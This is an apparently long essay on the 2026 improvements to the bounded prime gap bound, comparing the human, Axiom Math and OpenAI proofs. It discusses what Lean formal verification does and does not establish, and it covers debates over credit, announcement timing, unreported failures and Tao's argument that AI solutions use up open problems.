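Most of the improvement from 240 to 212 came from optimisation. The analytic ideas were Stadlmann's, and the degree of the polynomials did not increase. The extra computing power went mainly into finding and checking a better region. A sharper statement of the conditions also helped, but it is a refinement of her method.

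The proof of 186 contains more new mathematics. Its paired conditions on D and E allow a support that earlier authors had not used, and the correction recovers part of a term they had discarded. Numerical optimisation then determined the weights and the functions f and g. Measuring how many entries each idea saved would require repeating the optimisation without it. Su's account of the step from 188 to 186 suggests that the final entry, at least, needed considerable refinement.

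All three proofs use moduli larger than √x, as Zhang and Polymath had already done. Stadlmann's 2023 estimate raised the upper limit for these moduli from about x^0.5233 to x^0.525. Measured by the exponent, her proof of 240 uses about 24 per cent of the range from √x to x^0.525, Axiom Math's uses 56 per cent, and OpenAI's uses 97 per cent even without the correction. By this rough measure, a large part of the progress from 49 entries to 40 probably came from making fuller use of estimates that already existed in 2023. Little of the range is now unused, so further progress would need estimates for still larger moduli, a better support within the same range, or better functions on that support.

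On the ordinary simplex, Lewulis multiplied a product of simple fractions by a polynomial with only five coefficients, and the resulting function does slightly better than Polymath's large families of polynomials. For 53 entries, it raises the ratio from 3.98621 to 3.99017, which is still below 4, so the method still needs 54 entries on this region. For two primes, the choice of region has mattered more than the search for better functions on the ordinary simplex.

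For three primes, by contrast, Lewulis improved the bound on H₂ more than twelvefold with better functions, using only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and Polymath's enlarged simplex. The older bounds had relied on Zhang-type estimates, but the functions available for long tuples were so far from the best possible that improving them helped much more than those estimates had.

The final table gives the date on each manuscript, or the date of receipt for Song and Yue.

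| Author | Date (2026) | k | Bound | Main ingredient | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadlmann | 31 August | 49 | 240 | Relaxed estimates and limits on large divisors | None disclosed |
| Kintali | 1 September | 48 | 236 | Published estimates with new finite calculations | Several models helped to develop the proof, and Codex wrote the programs |
| Song and Yue | 4 September | 48 | 236 | Unknown | Unknown |
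| Charton and colleagues | 3 September | 45 | 212 | Stadlmann's method with optimised parameters | AxiomProver wrote the Lean certificate |
| OpenAI | 30 August | 40 | 186 | Paired conditions for dense divisibility, and partial recovery of b² | Proof credited to GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi | 4 September | 39 | 182 | Probably a refinement of OpenAI's proof | Astra wrote the manuscript |

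## What the computer checks established

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Axiom Math used it to verify the old bound of 246 before announcing 212, and both Axiom Math and OpenAI released Lean proofs alongside their new bounds. All of these proofs assume some results without proving them, and OpenAI's also relies on a separate program for the numerical work.

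### Writing the bound in Lean

A Lean user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, followed by a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Every condition the proof needs must be stated, including those a mathematician might leave implicit. For example, a lemma in Chen and colleagues' blueprint concerns the number of ways to write n as an ordered product of r whole numbers. The square of this number equals the number of ways with r² factors, as long as no prime divides n twice. For n = 2, there are two ways with two factors (1 × 2 and 2 × 1) and four ways with four factors. The equality fails for n = 4, which has three such products with two factors and ten with four, rather than nine. Lean would reject any proof of the lemma that left out the condition.

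The kernel can't tell whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and the bound on prime gaps is short enough to show how. In words, it means that however far along the number line one starts, there are two different primes beyond that point that differ by at most 186. In Lean this is roughly

The computer checks established that infinitely many pairs of distinct primes differ by at most 186. In formal notation, the statement is: ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ p < q ∧ q − p ≤ 186.

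Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℕ is the set of whole numbers from 0 upward. The formula follows Kim Morrison's entry for the 246 theorem in a list of formal problems on the Lean website, with 186 in place of 246. The primes p and q don't have to be consecutive, because any two primes this close are enough.

If the statement said p ≠ q instead of p < q, it would be much easier to prove, even though one of two different primes is always the smaller. When Lean subtracts numbers in ℕ, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 101 is 0. One could therefore always choose q = 2 and let p be any larger prime from n upward. The difference would be 0, and the theorem would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept this proof even if the 186 were replaced with 0.

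While working on *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Google DeepMind found several formal statements in the literature that did not match the problems they were meant to express.

A program called Comparator helps with part of this check. For the theorem *Almost all primes are partially regular*, Axiom Math put the formal problem in one file and the solution in another, so anyone with a Linux machine can use Comparator to confirm that the solution proves the stated problem. But Comparator only compares one formal statement with another. AxiomProver had translated the problem into Lean from an informal description, and a person still has to check that translation. In *Local Factors in the BSD Conjecture* (2026), another paper that AxiomProver formalised, the human authors explicitly take responsibility for the match between their text and the Lean version.

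### What a proof can take for granted

A Lean proof can also rely on results that nobody has proved in Lean. The simplest way is to write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. Another is to add the result as an axiom. The command "#print axioms" reveals both, because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that stands for "sorry".

The command doesn't show hypotheses, because they are part of the theorem. A proof of "if A, then B" can be complete even if nobody has proved A. In *On the number of elite primes* (2026), all 110 Lean theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but some take results from analytic number theory as hypotheses. The main theorem in *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 768* (2026) also depends only on the standard axioms, but has no hypotheses. The command gives the same result for both papers, so one has to read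 the theorems to see the difference.

A badly written hypothesis can be worse than a missing proof, because anything follows from a false statement. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, for example, limits the errors only for permitted remainders. If someone forgot this restriction, the hypothesis would also cover remainder 0. At most one prime leaves that remainder, far fewer than the equal share, so the hypothesis would be false and Lean would accept a proof of the twin prime conjecture from it.

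### Axiom Math's proof of 246

In August 2026 Axiom Math completed a Lean proof of the 246 theorem and of Maynard's earlier bound of 600. Aanegola and colleagues list 42 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. People wrote the blueprint, and AxiomProver wrote the Lean proofs, which now form the PrimeGapsLib library.

The blueprint runs to about 150 pages and follows stricter rules than an ordinary paper. Each lemma has exactly one conclusion and only the hypotheses it needs. It may cite only earlier entries, which rules out circular arguments. Every entry except the main theorems must be used later, so there are no remarks or corollaries. These rules split the argument into short tasks that AxiomProver could attempt separately. Entries link to the corresponding Lean code so that readers can compare the two.

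Humans therefore did a considerable share of the work. Maynard and Polymath had supplied the ideas, and Axiom Math's mathematicians had spelled out the steps before the AI system began. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes a similar division of work in an earlier project. Mathematicians wrote a blueprint of Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in 8 dimensions and began translating it into Lean. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then helped finish the translation in five days. The 24-dimensional case took another two weeks and more than 200,000 lines of code.

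Chen and colleagues state that their formalisation assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem "and no other results". The argument also needs the prime number theorem, which gives the average spacing of the primes, but Axiom Math built on a library by Alex Kontorovich and Tao that already contains a Lean proof of it. The team proved the numerical inequality for 50 entries by exact computation rather than assuming it.

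The Lean proof is incomplete because it assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. Number theorists use that theorem routinely, so the assumption casts no doubt on 246. Morrison's version of the problem does not include this assumption, and the entry lists no solution. The missing piece may be fairly easy to supply now that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is a theorem, because it implies a strong enough estimate.

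Axiom Math's Lean certificate for 212 covers less, because the new parts of its main inputs depend on the paper and on the team's other programs.

### OpenAI's files for 186

OpenAI published its formal proof in a repository called PrimeGaps186. The main file proves the theorem about admissible 40-tuples from which the bound follows. A user of a programmers' forum put PrimeGaps186 at 10 MB, or about ten million characters, and another put PrimeGapsLib at 4 MB.

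OpenAI names two groups of assumptions. The first consists of bounds on exponential sums. One of these sums is defined for a prime p and a number c that is not a multiple of p. Each triple of remainders whose product leaves the same remainder as c when divided by p contributes a complex number of size 1, and the total is then divided by p. The result is never larger than 3, because the terms largely cancel. If they all pointed the same way, the result for p = 101 would be about 99, since there are 10,000 triples. The bound of 3 follows from work by Pierre Deligne, who proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields in the 1970s. The other bound in this group also comes from established results.

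If the list of assumptions is complete, the Lean file must include a proof of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which Axiom Math assumed, and cover the estimates that OpenAI adapted from Polymath and Stadlmann. Formalizing these parts would be a substantial achievement, since a human referee would probably spend the most time on them. It would also help explain the size of the file.

The second group is the numerical bounds on integrals, which a Python program verifies outside Lean. There is little room for error, because in the final inequality the prime count exceeds the total weight by only a little more than 1/50,000 of that weight. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding, but somebody still has to check that the program calculates the right integrals and that its bounds are the ones assumed in Lean.

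OpenAI acknowledged that the formal proof had received little human review. According to a quotation on the forum, its repository notes included the sentence "No independent human semantic review." A semantic review checks that the formal definitions mean what they should. Suppose the definition of "admissible" required a tuple to miss a remainder on division by every positive whole number, not just by every prime. No tuple would qualify, because division by 1 always leaves remainder 0. The theorem about all admissible 40-tuples would then be true, but it would apply to no tuples. Trying to prove in Lean that OpenAI's own list is admissible would expose the mistake.

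According to the notes, OpenAI also had not established how many times "sorry" appeared in the whole file. This matters less than it sounds because a "sorry" in an unused lemma does no harm. Lean would normally warn about any others, and OpenAI reported a build without warnings.

MathWorld describes further automatic checks in which Comparator matched the proof with the specified formal statements, and both Lean's kernel and a separate checker called Nanoda accepted it, given the listed assumptions. Using two checkers is a sensible precaution because a second program is unlikely to have the same bug as the first. AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet*, a news item about Axiom Math's work on 246, mentions a demonstration in which a bug in the verification method let a false AI-generated proof through.

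Together, the Lean file, the published theorems on exponential sums and the Python program cover the whole proof of 186. As of 7 September, according to MathWorld, there was no known independent verification of all the parts together. Mathematicians have since worked with the argument, however. Kapila, for example, adapted it to groups of three primes. Adapting a method requires following how it works, though not checking the whole proof as a referee would.

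### Correct, checked and understood

A proof is correct if every step follows, even if no one has checked it. A person or a program checks it by going through the steps. Mathematicians understand it when they can explain why it works and use its ideas elsewhere.

Number theorists had studied and taught Maynard's method for years before Axiom Math checked the proof of 246 in Lean. AI-generated proofs are often checked before people understand them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing several hundred results from an internal model, with Lean proofs of some of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs,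 and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

One commenter on the programmers' forum thought the proof of 186 was probably correct but called it worthless because no mathematician would ever read 10 MB of Lean. The commenter thought that only another language model could build on the proof, and that it therefore added nothing to human knowledge.

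The MIT mathematician Henry Cohn made a more careful argument about AI solutions in general in a guest post on Tao's blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work that quick, untidy code leaves for later. Cohn argues that mathematics is about understanding and that answers are of limited use without it. People who lack understanding often don't know which question to ask, and an isolated answer is unlikely to be what they need.

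To understand a proof, readers also have to question it and reconstruct it for themselves, so a discovery creates a lot of work for other people. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it. Cohn concludes that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

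Cohn accepts that an AI solution can be correct and contain important new ideas, but complains that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions. Their proofs are often full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, which Cohn calls "math slop". Human proofs often start out this way too, but their authors try to clean them up. If an AI company doesn't clean up its proof, somebody else has to, and mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. Checking a proof in Lean can spare readers the work of looking for errors, but they still have to find out why the proof works.

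The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example of what a formal proof can leave out. The exact statement and proof of one of Bessis's own theorems were straightforward. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. According to a LessWrong post about the essay, Bessis says that AI-written Lean proofs lack useful abstractions of this sort.

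The complaint about 186 applies more to the Lean file than to the 39-page paper, which is written in ordinary mathematical language. The proof of the paper's central idea, splitting p³ between two conditions, takes about half a page. Cohn's description fits other parts of the paper better. The appendix adapts Stadlmann's estimate in fewer than three dense pages, mostly by listing changes to her lemmas, so a reader needs her paper alongside it. Her own proof of 240 is similarly demanding to read, so this style isn't unique to AI.

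One reply to the complaint is that mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and a reliable check makes this safer. Researchers can also reuse a lemma indefinitely once it is in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, as the Simons Foundation points out in *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Axiom Math organised PrimeGapsLib for reuse and put some of its files in a folder named "ForMathlib". OpenAI's single large file is harder to reuse because someone would first have to find the useful lemmas and separate them from the rest. Any theorem that relies on the file's main result also inherits its assumptions.

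People can also study a proof after a computer has found it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay for the blog Proofs and Prompts, that the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. Juhász agrees with Cohn about the purpose of mathematics, but he treats an AI proof as something people can learn from.

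The best example so far is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the results in OpenAI's October release. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes have real part 1/2. The weaker version requires only that their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Within two weeks of the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked the proof. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof contained no new concepts but connected old ones in ways nobody had noticed. The forum commenter thought mathematicians could not get that kind of insight from an AI proof.

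But this proof was unusually likely to find readers. It settled a famous problem, and it relied in part on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered, so both were well placed to read it. *Quanta* contrasted it with "other recent AI proofs", which experts had not unpacked. Interest in unpacking them was growing by 5 November, when a dispatch in the magazine's *Transformation* series was headlined "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs". Three weeks later, in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) raised the same question about the computer-verified proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, asking whether anyone would ever understand it.

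## The complaints about how OpenAI announced its result

Terence Tao objected within hours. On 3 September theHigherGeometer quoted Tao as calling the day's events an "unedifying spectacle", and agreed. The time encoded in the identification number of Tao's post suggests that it went up about two hours earlier. The post also mentioned a third company, so Tao was probably criticising the whole contest and not just OpenAI. Two days later Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete instead to "be the first to announce a new mathematical insight".

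*陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, by 梦晨 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, summarised what Tao wrote that weekend. Tao blamed the companies' deliberate choices, such as making no effort to gain human understanding, not working with experts in the field and not writing papers for peer review. Only some of this fits the prime gap results. Axiom Math's nine authors include experts like Ono and Thorner, and OpenAI published a 39-page paper along with its number.

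Other critics objected specifically to OpenAI's timing, the way it shared out credit and its silence about failed attempts. The wider quarrel soon led to a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, which Tao (2026) posted on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

### Holding the result back for a launch

Mathematicians often keep a proof private while they check it or try to improve it, and this is generally accepted. But in the 22 August post that passed on the rumour, theHigherGeometer objected to the alleged reason for the delay, writing that science by press release, done to raise a company's income or share price, "always feels icky". The poster considered waiting for a journal's embargo "acceptable", although mathematics journals seldom have embargoes. theHigherGeometer would prefer people to publish at once, as they can when they find a counterexample short enough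 to tweet.

The rumour is better evidence than most hearsay because theHigherGeometer wrote it down twelve days before OpenAI announced 186 and launched Astra. But it doesn't confirm why OpenAI chose that date, since anyone who knew of the result could have guessed that the company would save it for the launch.

It is also unclear how long the result had been finished. If the date on OpenAI's paper is right, the company had a complete manuscript for four days. For at least twelve days, it probably had some improvement on 246, though perhaps not yet 186.

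OpenAI has apparently not answered this complaint. It could hardly say it had to wait until Astra was public, because it had already published results from the unreleased model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI released ten proofs with Lean certificates on 1 August. At the time, Astra had no launch date and still had to go through a federal safety review before any launch. OpenAI could have released 186 in the same way.

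A better reply is that the work wasn't ready. Even on 3 September, the notes in OpenAI's repository listed checks that nobody had done. On this view, the company spent those days finishing the proof, and the launch happened to come at the end. The complaint would then concern a few days at most.

#### Would an embargo have been better?

If a university team had proved 186 and kept quiet for the same twelve days at a journal's request, other mathematicians would have been harmed just as much. Kintali, H. Zhang, and Song and Yue were all preparing papers around that time with bounds of 236 or 240, and they would have been just as unaware of the stronger result. The team would also have gained from the publicity, since one purpose of an embargo is to attract press coverage.

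The main difference is that by the time an embargo ends, referees have normally read the paper and journalists have had a chance to ask other experts about it. OpenAI's delay brought no comparable outside check. The journal also sets the date, so the authors can't move it to suit a product. These are real advantages, but they make the objection to OpenAI narrower than it first sounds. Holding back a proof for twelve days is ordinary, and it would probably have caused little comment if the company had used the time to have number theorists read it.

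The leak made matters worse because other researchers then knew that a smaller bound might be coming, but not how small it was or when it would appear. OpenAI could have ended the uncertainty by stating the bound in one sentence and promising the proof later.

### Why Stadlmann published on 31 August

Stadlmann had the most to lose from this uncertainty. She gave limited time in her paper as one reason for stopping at 240, but did not mention AI or a rumour. Some users of a programmers' forum concluded that she had known an AI result was coming and had rushed to publish before it. theHigherGeometer suggested the same thing, with a "perhaps". This is only a guess if it is based on the paper alone, because a mathematician can be short of time for many reasons.

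The press accounts are more specific. 梦晨 writes that Stadlmann had a first proof several months earlier and was working on stronger results when she heard that OpenAI was about to announce something on the same problem. She then uploaded the version she had, and said she could not compete with a company's computing power. Kowal, writing for the Polish site CHIP, also says that news of OpenAI's work was part of the reason she uploaded it.

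梦晨 cites Wikipedia for this, so the account is third-hand. The article's numbers are also unreliable. It gives Axiom Math's bound as 220 and credits the model Claude Opus 5.1 with lowering the record to 260, which is worse than the 2014 bound of 246. But it appeared five days before Mackenzie's article in *Science News*, which may have been Kowal's source, so the story of the hurried release did not start with Mackenzie's article. The story also fits what Stadlmann wrote in the paper about having developed more general results. A direct statement from her would be stronger evidence, but without one, the most likely explanation is that the rumour, or a private version of it, determined when she published.

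Stadlmann's remark about computing power is the only reaction from her that either account reports. She pointed to unequal resources and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking any rule. She had a point, because limits on time and memory kept her from using polynomials of higher degree. But computing power explains only part of the difference, because Axiom Math did not raise the degree either, and OpenAI's proof contains ideas that hers does not.

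Once Stadlmann's method was public, Axiom Math used it to remove four more entries from the tuple within three days. She might have made some of that improvement herself if she had been able to continue in private. But waiting would have been riskier than publishing early. If she had posted her bound of 240 a week later, it would never have been a record, and fewer people would have noticed the new method behind it.

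梦晨 quotes Maynard, Stadlmann's doctoral supervisor, as saying that computational methods are one of her strengths and were key to the result. Tao called the work an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath8b and noted that she had worked alone, using traditional numerical methods. According to 梦晨, she used no AI for the mathematics, the code or the writing.

### Overshadowing Stadlmann and Axiom Math

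Mathematicians who learn that someone else has solved the same problem often agree to post their papers together, or at least to acknowledge each other. Stadlmann follows the custom of acknowledgment in her introduction, where she credits Maynard with first bounding the distance between more than two primes and adds that Tao obtained a similar bound "around the same time". Critics complain that OpenAI timed its announcement to take attention away from two rivals.

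The evidence that OpenAI meant to deprive Stadlmann of the record is weak. OpenAI's paper cites hers as forthcoming, so the company seems to have known about it before it was public. It could have released its bound of 186 on 30 August, a day before her bound of 240 came out. Instead she published first, and OpenAI named her in both its paper and its launch post. OpenAI's later release may have been a courtesy or simply the launch schedule. The effect on her was the same either way, because most of the coverage came after 3 September and concerned the companies.

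OpenAI's timing looks more suspicious in Axiom Math's case, because OpenAI announced its bound of 186 within hours of Axiom Math's 212. A company doesn't launch its main model on a few hours' notice, so Axiom Math's announcement can't have determined the day of OpenAI's launch, though it could have determined the hour. Some observers thought that OpenAI had hurried out its proof in response, and the unfinished checks in the repository are consistent with that. But Axiom Math may have been the one that hurried, since its paper was a preliminary draft with old parameters still in the text, and by then anyone in the field who had heard the rumour had reason to expect a smaller bound soon.

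A similar dispute broke out five days later over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had solved several closely related problems. Scientific American (2026) reported that OpenAI had developed its proof over the preceding weekend. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI had already heard about the rival result.

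Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the two mathematicians' work had influenced the proof: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." His statement does not address whether the news led OpenAI to work on the problem that weekend or to publish when it did.

This second episode made the first look worse, but the two differ. On prime gaps, the rumour and the date on the paper both suggest that OpenAI had its result before Stadlmann posted hers. On Navier–Stokes, the critics suspected that news of a rival's result had prompted the work. Tao expressed a more general worry in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September. He wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a "massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it".

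#### A human rival

Mathematicians overtook each other long before AI. After Zhang's theorem in 2013, several people rushed to announce smaller bounds. 梦晨 reports that Tao remembers the time pressure leading authors to cut corners in their explanations and checks, and that he regards that race as an early sign of today's benchmark culture. If a professor with a better method had posted a bound of 186 three days after Stadlmann's paper, some colleagues would have thought it unkind, but few would have called it misconduct, since nobody owns an open problem and a stronger theorem is useful to everyone.

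In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) defends this freedom when discussing the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked for all these bizarre new identities. But Aaronson also thinks that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better.

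The comparison with Ramanujan holds for the right to prove theorems but works less well for what comes afterwards, because Ramanujan moved to Cambridge and spent years working with Hardy. The race of 2013 also ended in cooperation. Tao proposed the Polymath project on 4 June to turn the competition into joint work, and Maynard, who had overtaken the first phase's result, joined the second phase. A human rival normally stays in the field, gives talks about the proof and may later write a paper with the person they overtook.

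A company has no such ties unless it chooses to form them. It can also work on hundreds of problems at once, so it can overtake many young authors, while a human rival might overtake one or two in a career. A record on prime gaps also matters more to an early-career mathematician, whom it can help get a permanent job, than it did to OpenAI, for which it was a footnote in a product announcement.

By these standards Axiom Math deserves some of the same scrutiny. It also overtook Stadlmann, by improving her own method only three days after she made it public. It drew less criticism, perhaps because it credited the ideas to her and number theorists signed the paper. Those are good reasons to judge its conduct more kindly, but Axiom still found the better parameters before she did.

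### Sharing the credit

Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that OpenAI's October release attributed ideas badly and spread 372 results over 719 PDF files. She says mathematicians who publish must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If someone else's important idea was poorly explained the first time, they should explain it better. Journals enforce this by sending papers back for revision.

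The paper on 186 meets the first of these standards better than the second. OpenAI credits its starting point and main tools to the mathematicians who developed them, including Stadlmann, but readers need her 2023 paper beside them to follow the appendix. The launch post reached far more people than the paper, and it presents Stadlmann as the previous record holder, although the new proof depends on her earlier work.

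Part of the distrust came from earlier cases. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The ten proofs of August 2026 were real, and SiliconANGLE quotes Bloom as calling them "big news".

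There was also a complaint about attribution in August. According to Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in those proofs. This newsletter claim is unconfirmed and has no bearing on the prime gap paper, but it illustrates a limit of formal verification, since Lean checks whether an argument is valid and can't detect whether it was borrowed.

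#### The model and the people who ran it

OpenAI's paper names no human author, but the company wrote in its launch post that Astra "helped establish" the bound, which suggests that someone else contributed. OpenAI had been clearer in August, when it said that Astra had found the arguments and that humans had then prepared the manuscripts with the same model (thezvi quotes the statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The public learned of Su's part in the 186 result from a press interview.

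The omission matters because readers can't judge how much the model did by itself without knowing who chose the problem, who judged the intermediate results and who decided to try to improve on 188. Other mathematicians can also write to a named author when they get stuck. A clearer description is possible, as with the bound of 182, where a model wrote the manuscript and a named mathematician, Sharifi, prompted it.

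It is unclear how much credit an AI's operator should get. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) raises the question in *Initial Thoughts on RH* about Levent Alpöge, who had by then also proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Persiflage can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. The same doubt applies to anyone at a company with a model nobody else can use.

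Persiflage expects customs about credit to evolve and thinks that some of today's "squabbles" over recognition will soon seem peculiar. Persiflage also agrees with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman that people who prove theorems for personal glory are in the wrong place or time. This is a fair answer to people who only want to be admired, but less so to Stadlmann's generation, because universities still hire people largely based on the theorems credited to them.

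Crediting the human groundwork will probably remain the harder problem. Quanta reported that both AI-assisted teams in the Navier–Stokes case relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Stadlmann's 2023 estimate played a comparable part in the proof of 186. Even when a paper fully acknowledges such a debt, as OpenAI's largely does, headlines will still credit whoever took the last step.

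### The failures nobody counted

The case for disclosing failed attempts rests on how companies use their results. OpenAI presented the bound of 186 in a post about what its new model could do, and to judge that, a customer or a mathematician needs to know how often the model fails. Mathematicians don't usually report the problems they failed to solve, and those failures don't make their proofs any less valid.

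On 1 August, the day OpenAI published the ten proofs, Willison (2026) wrote that the company had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

A number appeared three weeks later. On 23 August Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, a post on the blog Galois Representations, quoted a source as saying that "word on the math streets of SF" was that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". Persiflage did not know how much of an insider the source was, or who the source had heard it from, and tagged the post "Rumors". The figure was within the range that Persiflage had expected, but the post also allows for confirmation bias. That was a sensible precaution for someone whose earlier post on the subject had the title *Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!*

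People dropped the caveats as they repeated the figure. On 2 September theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it on Mathstodon and worked out a success rate of about 2%. The post contrasted this with an imagined announcement in which a company simply shows its new model the prime gap problem and gets a huge improvement. But the 500 problems, if there were 500, belong to the August results. Readers can't tell from the figure how many attempts the proof of 186 took, or which other problems OpenAI tried alongside it.

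Even for August, the 2% could be wrong in either direction. One reader of the blog had heard that OpenAI had many unreleased results. If so, the ten proofs may have been selected from a larger number of solutions, which would make the true success rate higher. When asked, Persiflage could not say how this affected the figure.

The cost of each solution depends on how many problems OpenAI tried and failed to solve. OpenAI estimated that the tokens for the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. If it had tried 500 problems and spent as much on each failure as on each success, the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The cost could be higher, since a model may work longest on the problems it can't solve. Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, which would make all these amounts ten times larger.

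OpenAI's October release makes a low success rate plausible. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI claimed results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which problems are counted. None of these figures can confirm the rumoured 2%, because they come from a later effort on a different set of problems.

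The October figures resolve much of the complaint about that release, and a rate of 6% on problems that human experts had failed to solve is remarkable. But OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems without a result would also be useful, because it would show mathematicians where the model's methods were not enough.

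## Tao's argument that AI is using up good open problems

Unreported failures are also part of an argument Tao made in Mathstodon posts between 3 and 10 September. He thinks AI companies are using up the open problems that teach mathematicians the most and making it harder to find new ones. Prime gaps are a useful test of this because the bound stood at 246 for twelve years and then fell repeatedly within a week.

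### What Tao meant by "contaminates"

Tao used the word "contaminates" on 3 September, the day of the companies' announcements, but he was writing about the Navier–Stokes equations. The global regularity problem for these equations is to determine whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The problem was still open then, but Tao thought an AI-generated solution might soon appear "in a fashion that contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". OpenAI announced a solution five days later.

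A problem contaminated in this sense can have a correct solution, but that solution removes the main reason to work on the problem without giving mathematicians the ideas they hoped to get from it. Tao did not object to AI as such, and wrote that until recently Navier–Stokes had been on track to become one of the most promising success stories for AI assistance, with AI tools helping both to solve the problem and to prepare the next round of research.

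AI researchers usually use "contamination" to mean that the answers to a test have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may be remembering them instead of working them out. For example, a model trained after September 2026 may have read the proof of the prime gap bound of 186, so asking it to improve on 246 would no longer test much. Tao is concerned instead with what people can still learn from a problem.

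The word could also suggest that false results are getting into the literature. Spielman (2026), in *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, describes people who use AI agents to collect conjectures from the web, feed them to other agents and release whatever comes back. If such a paper is wrong, other mathematicians may believe the problem is solved, or feel obliged to find the mistake before they publish a correct proof. Better checking would prevent this but not the harm Tao describes, because a computer-verified proof leaves even less reason to look for another one. Spielman also makes a point close to Tao's, that people have less incentive to write a good solution once a poorly written one is online.

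### Why the answer is not the main prize

Tao's argument starts from why mathematicians pose problems. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so he expects a solution to the regularity problem to change little for them. The problem's value was supposed to come from the mathematics people would have to invent to solve it. Cohn takes a similar view of mathematics as a whole.

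On 10 September Tao admitted that mathematicians had played up solving designated problems and understated the playful exploration involved, to impress other people, including those who pay for research. He called this a "polite fiction", which did no harm as long as people had to explore to solve anything hard. Now, he argued, an AI system can pursue the stated goal directly, and "the problem is solved; but at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained".

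According to Liu (2026), Tao has also compared mathematics to a long hike and AI to a helicopter that drops people near the destination. The passengers arrive sooner but miss what they would have noticed on the way. Liu's article, *陶哲轩发出预警，AI会让我们失去下一代科学家吗？*, appeared in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

Prime gaps fit this premise well. Hardly anyone outside number theory needs to know that H₁ is at most 186 instead of 246. Number theorists cared about the bound because attempts to lower it produced methods they could use elsewhere. Maynard, for instance, soon applied the ideas behind his weights for short gaps to long gaps.

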